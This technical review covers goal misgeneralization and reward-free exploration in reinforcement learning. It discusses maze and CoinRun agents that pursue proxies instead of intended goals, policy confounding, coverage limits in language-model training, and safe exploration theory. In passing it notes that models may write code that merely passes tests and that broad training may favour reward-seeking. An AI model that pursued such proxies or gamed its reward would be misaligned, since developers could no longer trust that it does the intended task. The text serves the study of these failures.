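Agents don't always prefer shape to color. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The two studies used different networks, mazes and images, so a preference found in one may not hold in the other.

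Earlier training also affected what agents valued after later training. Brown and Young examined this in the 108 agents that had trained with only one object in the maze at a time. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. When the two objects shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

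The researchers built a simple model that reproduces these effects. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's value reaches a fixed target. Suppose every feature starts at 0, the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
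| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, a red cross is already worth 0.5 after the first stage because it is red. The second stage adds the other 0.5, divided between red and cross. The value of diamonds doesn't fall, because the second stage contains no diamonds. In this simplified version, the agent would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, although it most recently trained on a cross.

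The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. With 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents, it correctly predicted which object an agent preferred 79% to 88% of the time, depending on how one counts episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, but one that used every stage and ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order had only a small effect overall.

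These results suggest that where coverage is missing, an agent's behaviour depends on its network and its whole training history, in ways that researchers can partly predict. Such predictions could help a designer who can't build the missing levels, but the researchers had to fit their model to data from such levels, in which agents chose between pairs of objects that training had left out. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance, so a designer may be able to test simple training histories and extrapolate to longer ones. Each of the 298 agents was a single run, and all used the same network design and learning algorithm.

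### What the experimenters held fixed

In the experiments that varied the share of distinguishing levels, the researchers knew the proxy in advance. The regret-based methods didn't use this knowledge directly, but it determined which levels the researchers built, which edits they compared and which tests they ran. A designer who has no suspected proxy can't calculate this share.

Identifying the proxy is difficult even after training. The CoinRun agents had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The second part gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, agents reached it 114 times, and every time they went straight through and kept moving right, away from where the estimates were highest. The first part had learned something like "move right" and the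 second something like "be at the wall", from the same levels and rewards. Nobody could have told these proxies apart by watching the agent play the original game.

The mazes were also small enough to solve exactly. In the first two, the program that computed the true regret only had to find a shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it checked 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests. The best results in the table depend on this program, and no equivalent exists for tasks such as writing software or answering open-ended questions.

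These experiments varied which levels the agent saw, but not how thoroughly it explored them. In the gridworld study, every method used the same small bonus for random actions. A mouse that heads for an empty corner learns that the corner has no reward in that level, but it learns where the reward is only if it also comes across the cheese. A mouse that explored more widely might therefore need fewer levels where the goal and proxy disagree.

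Exploration also affects the regret estimates. If the mouse has never found the cheese in a level, its best score there is 0 and so is its estimated regret, even if the level is easy. The adversary then gains nothing by keeping the level. An exploration bonus might correct this by leading the mouse to the cheese once, which would raise its best score and therefore its estimated regret. None of these studies tested such a bonus, so their thresholds apply to agents that explore mostly by chance.

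## Experiments on exploration methods used in practice

RF-UCRL, the algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues, keeps a count for every state, action and step, which limits it to small environments. In their largest simulation, a grid of 21 by 21 positions, RF-UCRL and an agent that could see the reward divided their time much as they had on the chain of 31 positions. The researchers mapped the agents' visits after 30,000 moves, enough to try each move in each position 17 times on average.

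Exploring until the guarantee holds takes much longer. To see when RF-UCRL would stop by itself, Kaufmann and colleagues let it make up to 100 million moves (five million episodes) on the 31-state chain. They used runs of one million moves for the agent that could see the reward.

Counting also fails when states rarely repeat. A robot's joint angles or camera images are almost never exactly the same twice, so nearly every count would stay at one. Practical methods for such environments replace the count with a bonus that a neural network computes, but without the guarantee.

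### Rarity, surprise and skills

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) compared eight exploration methods that reward the agent for rare observations, prediction errors or diverse skills.

APT, for example, gives a bonus for rarity. It compares each new observation with a random sample of the agent's earlier ones and makes the bonus larger the further the observation is from its nearest neighbours in that sample. This is a practical way to pursue maximum entropy.

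Random network distillation (RND) rewards the agent for prediction error. It trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions are good for observations like those the agent has already seen and poor for unfamiliar ones. A related method, ICM, trains a network to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong.

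DIAYN encourages an agent to learn diverse skills by giving it a random label at the start of each episode and rewarding it for visiting states from which another network can predict the label. A mouse with two labels might learn to go to the pantry with one and to the corner room with the other. Once the network can always predict the label, this reward doesn't encourage the mouse to look for a third room.

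### Randomness that teaches nothing

An agent can collect a large bonus without learning much. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes an irreversible choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. If the agent chooses the display, it can press buttons and see partly random digits and colours in response. The agent hears the alarm in either case if it rings, and it already knows the rule that generates the display's output.

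An agent that inspects loses nothing, because it could generate the same kind of output itself by tossing coins. An agent that plays gives up an answer that no finite record can replace, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent.

Even so, several common bonuses are larger for playing than for inspecting. One of them gives 1/√(N + 1) for an observation that the agent has already seen N times in the run. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, so its bonus totals about 15 over 64 steps, whereas it can get about 23 by playing. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes this bonus skips the inspection.

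A bonus for surprising observations has the same effect. The first observation is equally surprising in both modes, but only the active display keeps producing random colours. The agent can't learn to predict these colours, so the bonus never runs out. A bonus for being able to influence future observations also favours the display, because its digits respond to the buttons.

Viteri and colleagues use other small environments to study state entropy and DIAYN. In each, one action at the start reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. The best policies for state entropy choose an uninformative random state and stay there. The best sets of DIAYN skills reveal the fact in at most half of runs.

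Rewarding the agent for changes in its beliefs works better, but the agent's behavior depends on how those changes are measured. Suppose there are 16 equally likely possibilities, and the agent can either learn four yes-or-no facts at once or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. The first option provides 4 bits of information and the second provides 3. If the bonus is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the 16 probabilities, it is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second. The agent then prefers the option that teaches it less, because it updates its beliefs three times instead of once.

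For a finite list of possible environments, Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain is always higher for the policy that collects strictly more evidence. To use this result, a designer needs such a list and a probability for every environment on it. The failures also concern policies that maximize each bonus perfectly. An agent still learning to do so will try many other behaviours, and its training data may contain evidence that its final policy would never collect.

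RF-UCRL doesn't have this weakness in the same form, because its bonus shrinks with every try, however surprising the result.

### A million steps without a reward

Laskin and colleagues tested the eight methods on three simulated robots with four tasks each. A two-legged walker had to stand, walk, run or flip; a four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run or jump; and an arm had to reach one of four positions. Each agent explored for up to two million steps without a reward. It then had 100,000 steps to learn one task using that task's reward. The researchers compared its score with that of an agent trained on the same reward for two million steps.

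The best methods reached 40% to 70% of that score. In half of the 18 comparisons, more exploration either didn't improve the result or made it worse. When the agents received the robot's exact position instead of camera images, an agent that hadn't explored did about as well as most of the others. The skill-based methods did worse than the rest.

Later methods did much better. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores from camera images, but notes that the environment is almost identical in the two phases. This is also true in the theory of reward-free exploration, so it doesn't make the test unfair, but the scores are weak evidence of what an agent would do in a new level.

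The second phase makes this benchmark easier than the protocol of Jin and colleagues, in which the agent can't return to the environment after it learns the reward. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) removed this advantage in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. In their framework, ExORL, an agent collects a million steps without a reward, the researchers label every step with the reward for some task, and a standard algorithm learns from the labelled data alone. They describe ExORL as a test of ways to scale up reward-free exploration with neural networks.

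The algorithm learned from a single dataset to make the walker stand and walk almost perfectly, but running was further from optimal. Averaged over four walker tasks, its performance was 106% higher with the exploratory data than with data from an agent trained only to stand.

For Cheetah, a two-legged robot, the data weren't good enough to learn to run well, probably because the agents had explored too little where the reward is high. With the arm, purely random movements produced better data than any of the exploration methods, which drove the arm into positions outside its workspace that were new to the agent but useless for the four tasks. A designer who wanted the arm to be ready for any reward would have needed data from those positions, so when data are limited, better coverage can lower the scores on particular tasks.

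### One network for many rewards

With ExORL, each new reward requires more training. A behavioural foundation model avoids this by learning many policies in advance. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as an agent that trains without rewards in one fixed environment and can then immediately produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards.

Many of these models use forward-backward representations. The idea starts from the formula for value, which multiplies how often a policy visits each place by the reward there. For an agent in state s that takes action a and then follows policy π, let M(s′, a′) be the discounted share of future time it spends in state s′ taking action a′. The value of the action is the sum of M(s′, a′)·r(s′, a′). The method trains two networks, F and B, each of which outputs d numbers, so that

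M(s′, a′) ≈ ρ(s′, a′) · [F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)]

where ρ is the share of the data at (s′, a′) and z is a list of d numbers that selects a policy. If we put this into the sum, F comes out in front and the value becomes F(s, a, z) · z, provided that z is the average of B(s′, a′)·r(s′, a′) over the data. When a reward arrives, the agent therefore computes one average and then always takes the action with the largest F · z.

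Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that this can be exact for every reward only if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. The open 11-by-11 maze has 58,080 such pairs. If d is smaller than that, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

This happens because computing z compresses a reward into d numbers. A reward for the maze has 58,080 entries, so if d is 100, some patterns of reward must average out to z = 0. Adding such a pattern to the cheese reward changes what the designer wants but leaves z the same, so the agent behaves as before. This is the same problem as with the two pantries whose features were identical, and more data won't solve it.

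Training can also fail because F describes what happens under the policy that z selects, and that policy is itself computed from F, so each changes whenever the other does. Zheng and colleagues trained F and B in an environment with three states and three actions, and the networks still hadn't converged to the right values after 100,000 updates. They then removed this circular dependence by learning F and B only for the policy that had collected the data, and improving on that policy once. This version, called one-step FB, converged within 40,000 updates, but a single improvement may not be enough to reach the best policy.

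They compared both versions with five other methods on data from ExORL. The table gives average scores over four tasks per robot, out of a maximum of 1,000. The methods had no further training once the reward was known.

| Robot | Forward-backward | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |

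No method did best on all three robots, and no average score reached two thirds of the maximum. A second benchmark used goal-reaching tasks, such as guiding a robot through a maze or moving a cube, and no method averaged more than 34 out of 100 in any of its environments.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports competitive results with a simpler approach. A network learns to predict its own representation of the next state, and an extra term in the training loss keeps the representations from all becoming alike.

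The step that turns a reward into z is another source of error. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that standard methods may reproduce high rewards inaccurately, which leads to a worse policy. The paper corrects z to bring the policy closer to the best one. A fit that minimizes the average error over the data gives little weight to a reward that appears in only a few states, although the task may depend entirely on those states.

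### Five rewards out of infinitely many

Zheng and colleagues tested 46 tasks in ten environments, or four to five rewards per environment. Good scores on all of them would not guarantee good scores on every reward. In the theorems, an adversary chooses the reward after seeing the data, whereas researchers choose test rewards that describe something a robot might usefully do. The rewards for standing, walking and running depend mostly on how upright the walker is and how fast it moves. Data that cover those two quantities well could be enough for all three tasks, even if they leave out most of the other things the walker's body can do.

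None of these benchmarks estimates the coverage ratio, on which the proofs depend. More test rewards of the same kind wouldn't fill this gap. Measuring coverage directly would be more informative, but Laskin and colleagues note that it is hard to find a general way to measure the diversity of data.

Preparing for fewer rewards often works better in practice. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must balance known objectives, such as speed and energy use, without knowing in advance how much each will matter. Plain forward-backward training did poorly compared with methods designed for this problem. They suspected that it spent too little time in the states that mattered for these objectives. When they used the known objectives to guide exploration and added a training signal from the observed rewards, their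 method outperformed the specialized ones.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a model for controlling a humanoid robot. The model learns from reward-free practice in a simulator and from recordings of human movement, which keep its policies close to the way people move. It can imitate a given motion or pursue a given reward without retraining. The recordings make the behaviour more useful, but they also steer practice away from movements that people don't make, so the model has had the least practice for rewards that call for those movements.

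### New starting points and new levels

All these tests use the environment the agent explored. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) tests whether wider exploration also helps when the environment changes. In its simplest experiment, an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid. During training, the agent always starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching another. In the test, it starts in a third corner.

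One agent explored by occasionally choosing a random action, and another added a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Both learned the best route from the original corner within 1,000 episodes, but only the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route from the new corner. The first agent had learned too little about the part of the grid off its usual route. The difference can't come from how a neural network generalizes, because both agents stored a separate value for every state and action.

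The agent could have reached the new starting point during training, so this is the kind of gap that reward-free exploration is designed to close. New video game levels are a harder test. Jiang and colleagues developed EDE, a method in which several networks predict the future reward. If their predictions differ, the agent needs more data, so it gets a bonus. If the networks all predict that the outcome is uncertain, the uncertainty is probably due to chance or to details of the level the agent can't see, so it gets no bonus.

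After 25 million steps of training on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, EDE had a median test score almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier method of its type. A version that gave a bonus for both kinds of uncertainty did significantly worse, as the example of the random display would suggest. On Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, EDE scored 11.7% after a million steps, while the same learning algorithm with its usual exploration scored 4.3%.

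*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) tests a simpler method called Explore-Go. Each episode begins with a period of pure exploration, and the agent then starts the task from wherever it ends up. The agent had to find a green vest in a first-person maze. Explore-Go hardly changed performance in training but significantly improved it in new mazes, including arrangements the agent couldn't have reached in training.

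These results show that exploration can make an agent more capable in new levels, but not that it makes the agent pursue the intended goal there. In the standard levels of CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the coin is at the end in both training and testing, so an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end gets the full score. To find out whether wider exploration prevents goal misgeneralization, researchers would have to use these methods on levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy.

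### Habits from a narrow path

In the maze and CoinRun experiments, the designers created the correlation between goal and proxy when they chose the levels. An agent can also create such a correlation by always behaving the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

In one example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a corridor and must go to the goal of the same colour at the other end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. The agent can remember the signal, but it finds an easier solution. It takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. It can then forget the signal and choose the goal based on its position.

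The researchers then put ice in the middle of the corridor, which pushes the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from episodes generated by its current policy, could no longer choose the right goal. During training, their scores in the icy corridor at first rose along with their scores in the ordinary one, then fell once the agents had settled on their two paths.

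The agents must therefore have learned to cope with being on the "wrong" path and later lost that ability. The relevant situations came up during training but were missing from the data that shaped the final policy. This problem does not arise in the proofs about reward-free exploration, because the planner uses the complete record.

Keeping more past experience helped in practice too. DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, continued to do well in the icy corridor when it kept its last 100,000 steps, but it developed the same habit as PPO when it kept only 10,000. Continuing to choose a random action 10% of the time prevented this, even with only 10,000 steps stored. For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones was enough to prevent the habit.

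The problem also affects agents that don't rely on memory. In another maze, the agent could see its row and column at every step, but its best route never left the top row, so it learned to ignore its row number. When an obstacle forced PPO agents into the bottom row, they performed badly. Suau and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which agents relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions instead of their surroundings. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, lists five studies with evidence of policy confounding. It is still unclear how common policy confounding is in realistic settings.

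Random actions don't always help. In a third environment, the agent has to pick up a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the end. It learns that it always has the key when it is near the door, so if it starts an episode near the door without the key, it doesn't go back for it. Adding random actions during training didn't prevent this, probably because a few random moves rarely take an agent all the way to the door without the key. Jin and colleagues' algorithm would treat being near the door without the key as a separate state and learn to reach it, but Suau and colleagues tested only random exploration.

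## What large training runs cover

A 13-by-13 grid in which each cell can be wall or floor has 2¹⁶⁹ possible layouts, or about 7 × 10⁵⁰. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their mice on about 1.6 million levels. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a much longer run, in which an agent practised a dungeon game for 20 billion steps and reached 71% of the maximum score. If every step had shown the agent a new maze layout, it would have seen about one layout in 4 × 10⁴⁰.

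Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. There are more possible sequences of eleven tokens than layouts of the grid, and about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. In the training run described in DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

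### Choosing the words but not the maze

These counts overstate the maze's difficulty. The mouse can't influence which layout it gets, so the number of layouts doesn't increase coverability, the smallest coverage ratio that any data could achieve. With 169 cells and four moves, coverability is at most 676, however many layouts there are. A network that has learned how walls work in general can also do well in mazes it has never seen.

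A language model chooses every token of its answer itself. For each possible answer, some policy always writes it, so coverability is as large as the number of answers. No dataset, even one designed with perfect knowledge, could cover 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ answers well enough to prepare for every reward.

A model that writes a single answer has no transitions to learn, because each token it writes is simply added to the end of the text. In the two-phase protocol of Jin and colleagues, such a model would not need the exploration phase, and the planner would receive a complete function that scores all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ answers. Real training scores only the answers the model happens to write, so the model lacks labels for the rest. A model that also runs programs, browses websites or talks to people has to learn how they respond as well, so it lacks both labels and knowledge of the transitions.

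### Practising what the model already does

Nobody can cover every possible answer, so developers apply reinforcement learning to a model that already writes plausible ones. They first train the model to predict text, and usually then train it on examples of good answers. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. An answer's advantage is its score minus that average, usually divided by the spread of the group's scores.

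The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a simple formula to predict how a behaviour will spread. If the behaviour appears in a fraction π of answers, and these have an average advantage of Ā, then each batch of training changes its log-weight by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour found in 20% of answers therefore grows 200 times as fast at first as an equally useful one found in 0.1%.

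Suppose a model solves a type of problem by brute-force calculation in 60% of its answers and by an elegant argument in 10%, and gets it wrong in the remaining 30%. Both methods always give the right answer, which earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.7, so both methods have an advantage of 0.3. With the constant set to 1 and no rescaling, brute force gains 0.18 in log-weight, the elegant argument gains 0.03 and wrong answers lose 0.21. The probabilities must add up to 1, so brute force rises to 67.5% of answers and the elegant argument falls to 9.7%.

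*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more detailed mathematical model. Training can lower the probability of a correct strategy if it is less general than its competitors. The paper predicts that a trained model will adopt easy, widely useful methods such as brute computation and abandon correct methods that are difficult and specific to one field.

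A behaviour that never appears can't spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in small language models with an artificial trait, varying the trait's initial frequency and its correlation with reward. The trait's measured spread closely matched the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its covariance with reproductive success. Traits correlated with reward became more common, but a trait that no answer displayed stayed at zero, however strong the correlation.

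In practice, very rare behaviours are almost as hard to reinforce as ones that never occur. Suppose a designer wants a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and the model does so in one answer in a billion. A run of 5.3 million answers would have about a 0.5% chance of including one such answer. Even if the reward function scored honesty correctly, the run would almost certainly contain no such answer to reward.

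The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that behaviours relevant to alignment can become much more or less common during reinforcement learning. The developers' predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. They compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, and used the predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed habits such as unnecessary formatting.

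### A thousand attempts at the same problem

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve new problems. They compared the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) with the trained model using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,000, so pass@k with a large k counts problems the model solves only occasionally as well as those it solves reliably.

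The trained models did better with one attempt, but in mathematics, programming and problems with images, the base models usually overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. In one comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, with up to 1,024 attempts each, both models solved 19 problems, the base model alone solved four, and neither solved the other seven. Answers in this competition are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model can guess them. The researchers also read some of the reasoning to check for this, and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they checked.

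Training can raise a model's average success while reducing its coverage. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average success with one attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. But with 1,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model would solve only one. The agents that Suau and colleagues studied lost abilities in a similar way after they settled on two paths through a corridor.

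Later work found exceptions. Nvidia trained Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for an unusually long time and on a wide range of tasks. On some of these tasks, the base model never found a correct solution, however many times the researchers sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time.

Training can only reinforce what the model produces, but it can still reach answers far outside the base model's practical range, provided that a series of easier successes leads to them. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the base model gets each right with probability 0.1. It would write the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, so no realistic sample would contain it. But if the same steps also occur in easier problems, the model can practise them there. Once each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the model solves the full problem in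 about 35% of attempts.

### Coverage of good answers

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how the base model affects the number of labels and the amount of computation an algorithm needs. It assumes that the model's preferences depend on a list of known features, and that the algorithm can look for answers only by sampling from the model. Good exploration can then find a near-best policy with few labels, even if the base model rarely writes good answers. But the computation must grow at least in proportion to the coverage ratio between the best policy and the base model. If the base model writes the best answer once in a million attempts, the algorithm needs on the order of a million samples to find it, no matter how it chooses which ones to label.

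The SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to this limit. It draws many answers from the base model and collects labels only for a small set that covers the feature directions. Methods that explore only by changing the model's weights provably can't always match it in a reasonable amount of time.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies where the base model's coverage comes from. It measures how often a model gives a response from the data less than 1/N of the probability it has in the data. If this is rare, sampling somewhat more than N answers and picking the best one works well. The usual measure of a language model, its average log loss, can be misleading about coverage. Suppose one model gives every good answer half the probability it should. Its average loss is 0.69 higher than a perfect model's, and it needs twice as many samples on every question. A second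 model is perfect on 99% of questions, but on the remaining 1% it gives good answers e⁵⁰ times too little probability. Its average loss is only 0.5 higher than the perfect model's, but it needs about 5 × 10²¹ times as many samples on those questions.

Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that training a model to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the log loss. This helps explain why reinforcement learning works on language models even though there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers.

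But the coverage in these results is much narrower than in reward-free exploration. The model has to give reasonable probability to answers that are good for one task, or to answers like those in its training data. To prepare for every reward, it would also have to try answers that are best for rewards nobody has in mind. To tell a goal from a proxy, it has to try answers on which the two disagree, and these may be rare among good answers. A programming model that nearly always writes honest solutions gives its developers little evidence about whether it would prefer correct code or code that merely passes the tests.

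### Labels and second chances

A wider range of answers also requires more labels. Labeling R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers at one minute each would take one person about 44 years of full-time work. DeepSeek avoided this by training on problems whose answers a program could check. For many tasks no such program exists, so developers have to use another model as the grader, and its grading mistakes become part of the reward.

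The theorems also assume that the agent can start again after every episode. This is easy in a simulator, but in the real world a sent email or a car crash can't be undone. The assumption matters because an agent preparing for every reward has to visit harmful states as thoroughly as useful ones. Suppose an environment with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps has a trap within easy reach. By Jin and colleagues' coverage guarantee, the agent would take each action in the trap in at least one of every 16,000 episodes. Over the 8 billion episodes given by the tabular formula in an earlier section, it would take each action there at least 500,000 times.

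*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that get no restarts and are asymptotically optimal, meaning that their performance approaches the best possible in any environment from a very broad class. Suppose such an agent stopped pulling a certain lever for good. Some environment in the class fits everything the agent has seen so far, but there the lever would now lead to the highest reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying the lever, and likewise every other option, however much evidence it has against them.

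If one of those options destroys the agent, the agent will eventually try it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer cause events that would destroy it. They assume that the agent can never reach a situation that guarantees almost the highest possible reward from then on. They also criticize the common assumption in reinforcement learning that an agent can recover from any mistake, because methods developed under that assumption may be reckless where mistakes are permanent.

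The guarantee of reward-free exploration is weaker in one way, because it covers a single environment with a known number of steps and requires accuracy only to within ε. The agent can therefore stop exploring, but it must visit every significant state first. If one of those states is fatal and there are no restarts, it can't finish. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor for exploration. Mentee is guaranteed to eventually do about as well as the mentor, which is a much weaker guarantee than being ready for any reward.

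### Exploring within a safety limit

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, take a more optimistic view. Their examples are self-driving cars and mobile phone networks, where engineers usually have a safe way of running the system before any learning starts. Every state and action has a cost, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most a limit τ. They make four main assumptions:

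- The agent knows the cost of every state and action in advance.
- It has a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by at least a known amount κ.
- Some policy has an expected cost below the limit by a margin Δ.
- Each episode begins in the same state, whatever happened in the last one.

The agent follows the baseline until it can estimate the baseline's cost accurately. It then considers every policy whose estimated cost, plus the largest possible error in the estimate, is within the limit. It runs the one it is most uncertain about, updates its model and repeats. Exploration stops when the error is small enough even for the most uncertain of these policies.

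This also prepares the agent for rewards whose best policies are unsafe, and the proof relies on mixtures. Suppose the agent follows the baseline in 99% of episodes and a dangerous policy in 1%. The mixture's expected cost is close to the baseline's, so it can stay within the limit. If the agent were still very uncertain about the dangerous policy, it would also be noticeably uncertain about the mixture and would have continued exploring. Huang and colleagues show that the error for any policy, safe or not, is at most about 2/κ times the error at which exploration stops, up to a constant.

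The agent therefore learns about danger by occasionally encountering it. If opening a trapdoor counts as 1 toward an average limit of 0.01 per episode, a mouse may open it in up to 1% of episodes, which allows 10,000 falls in a million episodes. This is acceptable if a fall bruises the mouse or wastes a minute, but the fourth assumption fails if a fall kills it.

The limit can be stricter, but the guarantee then becomes much weaker. When the agent must be safe while exploring but can later use any policy, the number of episodes grows as

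(HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

for rewards that add up to at most 1 per episode. Without a safety limit it is HS²A/ε², so if Δ and κ are fairly large, safety costs only a constant factor, as the title suggests. With Δ = 0.1, the factor is at least 100. If the agent must also obey a new safety limit when it plans, with a margin of 0.1 there too, the factor rises to about 10,000.

Neither Δ nor κ can be larger than τ. If ε is 0.1 and the designer allows at most one disaster in 1,000 episodes, the formula gives about 10 billion times as many episodes as it does without a limit. This is an upper bound, and a better algorithm might need far fewer. But some increase is unavoidable, because an agent that is allowed to open a door only once in 1,000 episodes needs about 1,000 episodes for each look behind it.

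Huang and colleagues also prove a version for low-rank MDPs, where the agent has to learn the features. In this version, the agent acts at random with probability κ/6 at each of two steps per episode. This can raise the expected cost by at most κ/3, which the agent allows for when choosing its policies.

A known cost function is the hardest of these assumptions to meet when the concern is an unintended goal, because a designer who could list the cost of every state would already have labelled the situations that matter most. The traps in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's argument are dangerous because the agent discovers them only by trying them.

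### A combination lock and a trillion mice

Developers with enough computers can run many episodes at once, but Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) prove in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* that this can't always replace learning step by step. In their setting, exploration happens in phases. In each phase, many agents play one episode each in separate copies of the environment, following policies chosen before the phase began, and they pool their records only when the phase ends. Training on large batches has a similar structure, because the model's weights stay fixed while it writes the answers in a batch.

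The proof uses a combination lock. At each step, one of A actions lets the agent continue and the others send it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The agents don't know the right actions in advance, so on average only one in A of the remaining agents gets past each step. A later reward may depend on the last step of the lock, so some agent has to reach that step to prepare for it.

Suppose the lock has 21 steps and four actions. With a single phase, the bound requires on the order of 4²⁰ mice, or about a trillion. With 21 phases, four mice are enough, for a total of 84 episodes. In each phase, they all follow the known part of the combination and then each try a different action, so they learn one more step.

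In general, with ρ phases and H steps, the number of agents in each phase must be at least of order A^((H−1)/ρ)/ρ. Ignoring constants, this lock requires about 500,000 mice per phase with two phases and about 50 per phase with five. The bound holds even if the algorithm is allowed to fail more than half the time. Barnea and colleagues explain that m agents can uncover only about log m / log A more steps of the lock in each phase. A developer who makes the batch 1,000 times as large therefore gains about five steps per phase when there are four actions, and fewer steps when there are more actions.

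They also show that H phases are always enough to keep the number of agents manageable in theory. Their algorithm, H-MARFE, looks for a policy to reach each state, as the algorithm of Jin and colleagues does, but it works in phases that each cover a single step of the episode. After each phase, it uses the model learned so far to find the policies for the next phase.

H-MARFE needs on the order of S⁶H⁶A/ε² agents per phase. With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, that is about 6 × 10²¹ agents, compared with 8 × 10⁹ episodes for the best algorithm that adjusts its policy after every episode. It is an open question whether exploring in parallel has to take so much more data. The lock is an extreme case, because a single wrong move ruins the episode. Many real tasks let an agent recover from a mistake or reach the same place by several routes, and large batches are more useful there.

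### What broader training selects for

Developers can still train on many more kinds of task than they do now, which should eliminate proxies that work in only a few of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

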